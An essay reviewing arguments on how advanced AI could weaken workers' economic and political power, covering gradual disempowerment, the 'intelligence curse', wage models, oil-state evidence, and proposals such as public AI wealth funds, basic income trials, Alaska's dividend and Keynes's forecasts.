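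The paper begins with the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to serve everyone else. People might still get richer through shares or state payments while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which it calls absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

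The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it harms. Human culture might also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

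A state needs its people for money, force and administration. If it can tax AI companies instead, it gains less from educating its citizens. If AI replaces soldiers and police officers, fewer people can refuse an order, which Amodei also fears. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need another AI to understand them. Politicians would still win elections, but they would ask AI which laws to pass.

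Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as it stopped needing them. Regulating culture has a similar drawback, because it lets the government decide what people may hear. This argument is probably the strongest part of the paper, and it holds even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

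The paper is less convincing on why people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who noticed that they were losing influence might interrupt it, for example by slowing AI down or reserving some jobs for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to fight such rules, and that countries would fear falling behind. This is plausible, but it describes incentives, not a trend that has been measured yet. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

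### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil can get rich without a productive population and often neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money or can threaten the institutions' hold on power. By this reasoning, a government that lives off AI would get little return from funding schools, and a company that relies on AI would get little from paying good salaries.

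Drago and Laine agree with the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but they ask who would still have a reason to fund the schools.

They also expect society to become static. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. That gives a newcomer with a good idea a chance against a rich company. AI talent can be copied, so rich people and companies could buy skilled work directly, and whoever was rich when AI arrived would probably stay rich. In their best case, society would resemble Norway but be richer, more unequal and more static.

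Drago and Laine mostly fear that power will pass to the people and companies that own AI, while Kulveit and colleagues also fear that it will pass to AI systems that nobody really directs. Drago and Laine propose that the curse would be taking hold if taxes on AI companies approached the share of revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022.

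### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that labour would lose its value even if AI were better at everything. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that it is possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs even if AI surpasses them at every conceivable task. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

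Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 1,000 contracts or answer 100 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer one letter. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only one. Both would therefore gain if the AI's owner gave the person five contracts for each letter. The person would get five contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner would give up five contracts per letter instead of ten.

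Transaction costs can make this trade unprofitable. The AI answers a letter in 36 seconds, so a person who spends an hour answering one saves it 36 seconds. If the AI takes 40 seconds to explain the job and check the answer, its owner is better off without the person, even if the person works for free.

Cheap computing creates a different problem. If the AI takes 36 seconds to answer a letter and an hour of its time costs $1,000, no owner will pay a person more than $10 to answer one. If the price falls to $10 an hour, the most a person can earn per letter is ten cents. Contracts get cheaper too, so ten cents still buys ten of them. But rent won't fall by 99% just because computing did, so the person may not be able to afford a home despite still having a comparative advantage.

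In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term and even make them more productive, but he thought AI would eventually become so cheap and effective that this would "no longer apply". By January 2026 he treated comparative advantage mainly as an objection to answer. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he wrote, even tiny transaction costs could make trade between the two pointless, and wages might be very low where trade continued.

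He had always expected the principle to fail eventually, but now he expected it to fail sooner, mainly because AI was improving faster than workers could retrain and developers were quickly fixing the weaknesses that would have left people something to do. He also noticed that AI seemed to be advancing from lower to higher levels of human ability. People can learn a new trade more easily than they can become cleverer, and he feared that those with the least ability would form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

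Amodei sounded more hopeful in May. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told an audience in New York that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Amodei had made nearly the same point in both essays, though Lichtenberg presented it as a change of narrative. Amodei also repeated his warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

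### What happens to wages in economic models

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen in the long run if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computing power grows without limit and that competitive markets pay workers what their work adds to output. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would waste computing power.

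In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage equals the output that could be produced with the computing power needed to replace that worker. As computing power grows, output keeps growing but wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains at the top of the range would add only 10²⁸.

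Workers as a group don't become poorer in this model than they were before AGI. Restrepo reasons that they could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least as much as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they need land or minerals that AI businesses also want. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that he compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is partly automated, so workers could still end up poorer than they are now. The three also warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than their work is worth.

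The change could take a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do. It found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start with a partly automated economy and find that wages can collapse. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, measured by the computing power each task requires. At first this can raise wages, because cheap machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain. But if there is a hardest human task, workers compete with machines for everything once machines can do it. Korinek and Suh simulated this happening within 5 years and within 20 years. Output grew roughly ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapsed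 as the economy neared full automation.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a fixed share of income if there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do. If physical work earned 30% of income in that model, workers would still receive 30% however much computing power grew. Amodei doubts that physical work will protect people for long, since AI will also speed up the development of robots.

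People could also refuse to automate some jobs. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. *What will remain for people to do* argues that some tasks will stay human because people want human moral judgement in them. Reserving the jobs of judges and lawmakers for humans would also keep the power of those jobs in human hands, but very few people hold them.

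Workers' political power probably depends more on labour's share of income than on the level of wages. As long as workers produce most of what a country consumes, a general strike can bring the country to a halt. If their work were worth 1% of output, they could all be richer than they are today, but a strike would do less damage than an ordinary recession. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that with AGI "we would not be missed".

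### Fortunes larger than Rockefeller's

In these models, most of the income would go to the owners of computing power. Amodei compares the fortunes this could create with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effect. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, roughly the annual GDP of the United States. Some personal fortunes would then be well into the trillions.

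Wealth does not automatically give its owner control of the government. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Rockefeller's Standard Oil, and two years later the country adopted a federal income tax. But the government of his day did not depend on him for economic growth. Amodei worries that because data centres already account for a substantial part of American growth, the government has a reason to favour the companies that build them, and those companies are reluctant to criticise the government.

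### The evidence from oil states

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes governments less democratic. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spending high, which weakened demands for democracy. They could also pay for larger security forces. And their people were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make a population push for democracy.

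Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may get the cause wrong. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it never developed other industries, and it might have been a dictatorship even without the oil. So they followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and tested whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

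Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that looking at such a long period hid a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Once governments gained control of that profit, oil wealth did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

The case that oil has kept dictators in power since the 1970s seems fairly good, but the case that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

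Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they feel threatened, and Oman's sultan had taken power during a rebellion. Omanis benefited greatly without gaining much say in government.

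The comparison between oil and AI is useful but loose. AI could be worse than oil because an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and because oil runs out while AI keeps improving. If Eibl and Hertog are right, an AI army that removed the threat of rebellion would also remove a reason for rulers to be generous. But many of the countries adopting AI fastest are established democracies, as Norway was when it found oil. Private companies also own most AI, whereas the harm from oil appeared once governments controlled the profits. The AI version of the resource curse might therefore begin with companies strong enough to resist taxation, a danger that gets little attention in the oil studies.

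### Votes, courts and pensioners

People can vote whether or not they work. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, which shows that a large group can keep its power after it stops producing anything. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and people still run the government that counts their votes. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole population is in the position of pensioners.

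Being needed has not always given people political power. American plantations depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people, which gave plantation owners a strong reason to deny them any rights. Labour gives people power when they are free to withhold it, and part of that freedom came from laws and moral beliefs that might survive automation. The leverage argument therefore explains some of the history of democracy, but probably not most of it.

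Courts need somebody to carry out their rulings, even if they don't need the public's labour. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026), who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, doubts that legal rights can protect people by themselves. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. He argues that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation to use force and collect taxes, and that AI may end this need. People could then be losing power while still voting. A defender of the courts could answer that AI officials might obey judges more reliably than human officials do, but that would depend on who trained the AI.

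AI could also help citizens organise. Drago and Laine, who are otherwise pessimistic, mention a possible exception: people without jobs could spend all their time on politics, perhaps with new AI tools for coordinating. A tenants' group that could never afford a lawyer or a researcher might use AI to do the work of both. But Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Citizens would have the best chance of securing new rights while governments still need their work, so it makes sense to do this before automation has gone far.

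Ball's team, which introduced itself in August 2026, asks "how should free society be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency" as AI transforms it. Ball, giving his own views rather than OpenAI's, offers principles more than answers. He argues that human institutions should keep directing world affairs, and that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this means some loss of security and growth. When an AI does something that could seriously harm bystanders, he thinks it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation.

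Ball takes his model from the American founders, who set ambitious people against one another so that none could dominate. That requires ordinary citizens to have some power of their own. He wants them to have broad access to AI and control over it, which may be the best available substitute for the power to strike. But most people would rent their AI from a company that could cut them off, whereas they own their labour.

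## Who owns the wealth that AI produces

People who can no longer earn much from their labour would need to own other assets or depend on someone who does. Altman and Amodei have proposed ways to share the income from AI. Suleyman expects AI to increase wealth broadly but hasn't explained how, and Hassabis wants economists to work out how to distribute it. The proposals differ in who pays, who holds the assets, who receives the money and who gets a vote.

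### Altman's plan to make everyone a shareholder

In *American Equity*, an early blog post, Altman argued that every adult citizen should get a yearly share of US GDP. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per person and eventually total 10 to 20% of GDP. He already saw ownership as a matter of power as well as income, writing that automation would by default concentrate "wealth (and therefore power)" in very few hands.

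In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) proposed taxing large companies and private landowners to fund payments to every citizen over 18. Companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund 2.5% of their market value every year in newly issued shares, which would shrink existing shareholders' stakes. Landowners would pay the fund 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to citizens, who couldn't sell or borrow against future payments. Altman preferred a tax in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them offshore, and because people who own shares want the companies to succeed.

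Altman assumed that US companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion, that both would double in ten years, and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%. With 250 million adults, that gives:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million = $13,600 a year each

He rounded this to about $13,500. Half of it depends on the assumption that values would double, and at 2021 values the levy would have produced only $6,800. US listed companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. If land were still worth $30 trillion, the same levy would pay about $8,500. That would help a poor family a great deal, but few people could live on it unless AI made housing and food much cheaper, as Altman expects.

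The plan could also give citizens a lot of control over companies. If they kept all their shares, they would own about 22% of every large company after ten years and about half after 28. But Altman didn't specify whether the shares would carry votes, and people who needed money would sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and company insiders and traders accumulated large blocks of shares.

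Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to set a fixed range for the tax, to keep people from "consistently voting themselves more money". The range would also protect the payment from a hostile legislature. But citizens would give up some of their power over the tax in return for shares that might carry no votes.

### From cash to compute and a public fund

In 2024 Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. TechSpot quoted him as saying that everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. A longer quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* shows that he thought of having a slice as owning part of the economy's productivity. He didn't say who would run the data centres or set the terms of use.

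By the spring of 2026 he had moved further away from cash payments. "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did", he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter writer Weeks. He now preferred collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he still thought a fixed payment could be useful, but that it would not be enough once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital.

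Earlier that April, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had proposed a form of collective ownership: a nationally managed public wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, as Fortune (2026) reported. The paper also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, according to The Decoder. Working four days for five days' pay would raise hourly wages by 25%. Employers would have to fund that rise unless AI made their staff that much more productive, and people without jobs would gain nothing from the shorter week.

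OpenAI offered grants of up to $100,000 for work on these ideas, and had received more than 400 responses by June. By July it was discussing a first step with the Trump administration. Altman, who had raised the idea of a government stake early in the year, suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company would donate the shares to a pooled fund. Ideally, other AI companies would give similar stakes. One possible route was the "Trump accounts" that opened that month, which put $1,000 in an index fund for every American child born between 2025 and 2028, as Sidar explains in *Every citizen a shareholder*.

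A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get around $7 a year. The stake would have to grow enormously, or many more companies would have to join, before the payments could replace a wage.

### Amodei's proposals for jobs and income

Amodei puts more effort into slowing the loss of jobs. In his June essay on policy, he worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where growth comes easily and sharing it becomes the main problem. He proposes responding in three stages.

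Amodei proposes that governments first measure job losses better, because they have data that AI companies lack. They should then offer incentives to keep people employed, such as tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and wage insurance. Under his version of wage insurance, someone who loses an $80,000 job and takes one that pays $50,000 would receive the $30,000 difference. He thinks governments should readily accept that such measures are inefficient, since AI should raise productivity by more than they cost. He would move to long-term support, such as a basic income or capital accounts for everyone, only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for this support.

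Some evidence supports wage insurance. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme that temporarily paid up to half of the lost wages of older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. But wage insurance only works while there are other jobs to take, so it suits a difficult transition better than a world in which AI does nearly everything.

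Anthropic has gone further towards supporting shared ownership than Amodei's essay does. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets before AI's gains arrive instead of taxing the gains afterwards. Senator Bernie Sanders also quotes Anthropic as supporting "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I."

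In these plans people mostly receive money under rules that governments set. Workers who keep their jobs would also keep some leverage, which is a good reason to try the employment measures first. Amodei considers meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than income, but he thinks policy can only give society time to work them out.

### An economy in which AI hands out the rewards

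In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had suggested that once AI was so cheap and capable that people could add little to the economy, there might be "a capitalist economy of AI systems". These systems would give people large amounts of resources through a secondary economy, based on what the systems thought made sense to reward in humans. Their judgement would "ultimately" derive from human values. He also mentioned Whuffie points, a reputation-based currency from Cory Doctorow's fiction.

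A cellist in such an economy might earn a comfortable living because AI systems valued her playing, or her care for her elderly father. She would have things to do and people who admired her for them. But if the systems came to value the cello less, her income would fall, and she might have nobody to appeal to. Employers and welfare offices make similar judgements today, often badly, but people can change employers and vote out governments.

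According to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026), Altman rejected a future in which AI decides which tasks to reward, and said the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", in his November post on X.

Altman's description of the future he rejects fits Amodei's passage so closely that he may well have had it in mind. But it is an incomplete answer to Amodei, who never recommended that future. Amodei offered the idea as one of several possibilities, all with "tons of possible problems", and warned that some directions could be exploitative or dystopian. His 2026 proposals rely on governments and taxes instead.

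He did identify its main weakness. Amodei explains where the AI's criteria would come from, but not who could change them. An AI might learn what people value in 2030 and still reward it in 2060, when most of them want something else. Even if it kept up with their values perfectly, the AI would still decide what each person deserved.

O'Shei replied to Altman that AI already influences what gets rewarded, because many industries favour whoever uses it most and best, and that OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible. That is true, but employers and customers still hand out those rewards, and voters can restrain employers through labour law. An unconditional income would be a better answer to the AI-run economy than a promise of human control, because nobody, human or AI, would have to judge whether the cellist had earned it. Amodei suspects a basic income would be only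 a small part of the solution, and Altman has lost some of his faith in it.

### What $1,000 a month did

Altman began planning an experiment on basic income in 2016, and later helped fund it through the non-profit OpenResearch. Researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The larger payment came to $12,000 a year, close to what Altman had promised from the American Equity Fund.

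In 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in "The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income" that recipients were about two percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, they earned around $1,500 a year less, or about 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Their partners also worked somewhat less. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers found no sign that they had used the money to find better jobs.

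In a companion study, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients' stress and mental distress fell considerably in the first year, but that this improvement had disappeared by the second. They found no improvement in physical health. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to other people.

Whether working less is a bad result depends on what the money is for. It is bad for a government that wants to keep employment high, but a parent who gives up an evening shift to be with a child has used the money to choose how to spend their time. Few people stopped working, which is evidence against the fear that a modest payment would make most of them idle.

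The study can't show much about life after AGI. Participants knew that the payments would end, so leaving a career would have been risky. Employers also still wanted their labour, and there were too few participants to affect local rents or wages. A separate paper from the project found that the payments had little or no effect on participants' political views and participation, so a basic income by itself would probably not make people more active in politics.

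### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend for much longer, since 1982. The money comes from the Permanent Fund, which the state set up in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue. Oil companies pay royalties on state-owned oil, a state corporation invests the money, and residents all receive the same amount, whatever their age or income. The 2023 dividend was $1,312 each, according to Fortune (2024). Prospect contrasts this with Norway, which uses its much larger oil fund to support a generous welfare state instead of sending people cheques.

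In "The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers", Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably used the money to work less, while residents' extra spending created work for others, such as in shops and restaurants. If robots did that work, the spending would mostly create demand for more robots, so the result may not hold in an economy run by AI.

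In 1999, about 83% of Alaska voters rejected a proposal to let the government spend some of the fund's earnings. Politicians respected the vote for years, but when oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for money in the annual budget like any other spending.

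The following year Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts. Paying for them would have required deep cuts to other state spending, including the state university, and his opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. The dividend rose to $3,284 in 2022 and fell back to $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans are therefore decision-makers as well as beneficiaries, but their influence comes from voting for the people who write the budget. Their claim on the fund as residents gives them no formal power over it. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the yearly payment. The designers of a national AI fund could make the same mistake, and it would matter more if people had no wages to fall back on.

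### Whether owning a share gives people a say

Ownership can mean very different things, as the four main options show:

| What people get | Income | Control | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | A set sum, which grows only if the law requires it | Free choice of what to buy, but no say in the companies | A legislature cuts it or lets inflation reduce it |
| Non-voting share | Rises and falls with the company's profits and price | No say in the company | People sell it, or the company issues more shares. If a fund holds it, politicians can redirect the returns |
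| Voting share | The same as a non-voting share | A vote on directors, which matters only if many owners act together | The same ways, and founders can hold shares with extra votes |
| Compute allowance | Whatever a buyer will pay for the computing time | Choice of what an AI works on, within the provider's rules | The provider changes the terms or closes the account |

A compute allowance is the only one of these that lets people give AI a task directly. A patients' group could pool its members' slices and have AI study a disease that no company wants to work on. But the slices might be small. If the world's AI capacity sold for $4 trillion a year and everyone on Earth shared a tenth of it, each person's slice would be worth about $50 a year. Many people would sell theirs to pay the rent, so most of the shared capacity could end up with the same large companies as before.

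A share that someone owns outright is the hardest to take away, because the US government has to compensate people when it seizes their property. But a single shareholder's vote has almost no influence among billions, and shareholders elect directors but don't normally decide whether a company releases a model. Voting shares give the public real influence only if someone casts the votes together.

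Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in half of their stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had also called for the government to have half the seats on each company's board.

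The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, just over $1,000 for each American. Altman's 2.5% levy on the same companies would raise the same amount in its first year, but the fund would give far more control over them. The commission would have half of the votes, enough to stop a board from acting, though not always enough to force it to act. OpenAI's 5% would not be enough to stop a board, even if those shares carried votes.

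Citizens would still have only indirect control, since they elect the politicians who choose the commission that casts the votes. A president could try to fill the commission with loyalists or friends of the industry. Fortune (2026) raises the question of what happens if AI companies fail and their shares lose value. Sanders' office answers that the companies would bear the losses, but that can't be entirely right, because the fund would own half of the stock and its dividend would shrink too.

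### Dividends and regulation

A public stake could also make voters less willing to restrain AI. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) points out that Alaska's dividend turned an abstract fund into a cheque that households defend, and that an AI dividend would build support for AI profits in the same way. The analysis, written for investors, treats this as an underrated advantage, but it is a danger for anyone who wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Suppose a regulator delays a new model for six months because it might help people to build weapons. If every family expected a smaller cheque as a result, the regulator would face opposition from voters as well as from the company.

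Government officials would have the same conflict. Axios noted that if the government took a stake in OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. In June the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models, which showed how much such a decision can cost a company.

Some critics therefore see these plans as a substitute for regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) instead favors public AI, which public institutions build and run. One example is Apertus, a Swiss model that can't match the best commercial models but is far more transparent. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want governments to regulate AI as they regulate airlines and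 drug companies, which doesn't require owning a stake in the companies.

Tech Policy Press is harsher about OpenAI's policy paper, calling it a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy. For example, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start businesses with AI but gives neither federal nor state government a role in doing so. The criticism is fair for the passage on entrepreneurs, but less fair for the higher capital gains tax, which would cost OpenAI's own investors money.

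The best reply to the critics is that regulation and redistribution solve different problems. A safety agency can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't support someone who has lost their job. Governments can also do both. Norway owns two-thirds of Equinor, its largest oil company, and still regulates the oil industry strictly. Amodei proposes mandatory testing and income support in the same essay, so the critics' charge doesn't fit him well, although his company's draft bill was weaker on testing than the essay was.

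Norway also reduces the conflict of interest by investing its wealth fund only abroad, so officials don't raise the fund's returns by going easy on Norwegian companies. The main purpose of this rule is to keep oil money from overheating the economy at home. A tax on AI companies could likewise pay for an American fund that holds a broad mix of the world's shares and bonds. The fund OpenAI proposes would instead invest across the AI economy, which would give citizens more of the gains if AI succeeds but also more reason to oppose anything that slows it down.

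## Keynes and earlier forecasts of abundance

The hope that machines will make everyone rich enough to stop working is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who presented the idea to student societies in 1928 and expanded it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, after the Great Depression had begun. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. That requires income per person to grow by only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

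Keynes concluded that people could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, by about 2030 if there were no major wars or large increase in population. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel regardless of what others have, and relative ones, which come from wanting to feel superior. He thought relative needs might never end, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn their energies elsewhere. He expected a temporary period of "technological unemployment", in which machines would replace workers faster than people found new uses for labor.

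Keynes thought a rich economy would need very little work. He forecast a fifteen-hour week because he expected people to be so used to working that they would be unhappy with nothing to do. They should therefore share out whatever work remained in three-hour shifts.

That would only postpone humanity's "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic need "to live wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes dreaded the change, because people would have to discard within a few decades habits bred into them over countless generations. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" like the one he thought he saw among the wives of rich men, who no longer had to cook or mend and had found nothing they enjoyed more. He gave no evidence for this beyond his own impressions. He thought most of the idle rich had failed to live well, but he was sure everyone else would learn to do better.

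### How the forecast turned out

Both of Keynes's assumptions failed. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has grown from about two billion to more than eight billion. His income forecast still came true. Crafts (2021) shows in *The 15-Hour Week* that British income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, so it would be within Keynes's range in 2030 even with no growth after 2011.

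Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of essays by economists, report similar success elsewhere. One contributor, Benjamin Friedman, calculated that American income was on course to rise slightly more than eightfold by 2030. Another, Fabrizio Zilibotti, found that income per person worldwide had roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 2000. But average income in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000 was still only about 6% of the average in rich countries, and Keynes had left poor countries out of his forecast.

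Working hours fell too, but by much less than he expected. These are average hours per week over the whole year, so longer holidays lower the figures:

| Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 63 (1870) | 26 (2017) |
| France | 61 (1870) | 28 (2000) |
| Britain, men only | 48 (1931) | 35 (2011) |
| United States | 35 (1970) | 35 (2005) |

The German figures come from City A.M.'s *Are we working more than ever?*, the French from Our World in Data, the British from Crafts and the American from Richard Freeman's essay in Pecchi and Piga. The figures aren't perfectly comparable because, according to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025), the early data cover full-time production workers outside farming, while the data since 1950 cover everyone with a job. Part-time workers therefore account for some of the fall in Germany and France.

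Europeans and Americans used their growing productivity differently. In the mid-1970s the British, French and Germans worked 5 to 10% more than Americans, but by 2000 they worked 70 to 75% as much. Over roughly the same period, output per hour rose by 83% in France and 38% in the United States, so the French took a large part of their gains as free time. In the United States, hours per adult rose by about 11% between 1970 and 2005 because a larger share of adults had jobs.

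Weekly hours also leave out retirement, so they make Keynes look more wrong than he was. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Paid work fell from 38.5% to 22.8% of his remaining waking hours, and the time left for leisure and housework rose by 58%. Crafts thinks that if Keynes had made his forecast for a whole lifetime, using the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s predicted, he would have expected a rise of only 53%.

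That comparison favours Keynes because it counts housework as free time. British men did much more housework once their wives had jobs, and their leisure excluding housework rose by about 42%, compared with the roughly 56% that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected. Avenir Suisse's *The Figure* puts average lifetime work at roughly 20 hours a week for a 20-year-old student today, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930. People gained a great deal of leisure, but much of it comes at the end of their lives.

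### Why people kept working

Keynes assumed that people would want more leisure as they got richer. He overlooked that a higher wage also makes leisure more expensive. A plumber who goes home an hour early gives up $20 if he earns $20 an hour, but $100 if he earns $100 an hour. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in Pecchi and Piga's book, argue that the example of English gentlemen misled Keynes. These men lived on land and investments, so they lost no income by taking an hour off. Becker and Rayo compare them with the citizens of Gulf states such as Kuwait and Qatar, who live largely on oil revenue and, according to hearsay, work three or four hours a day, which is close to Keynes's figure.

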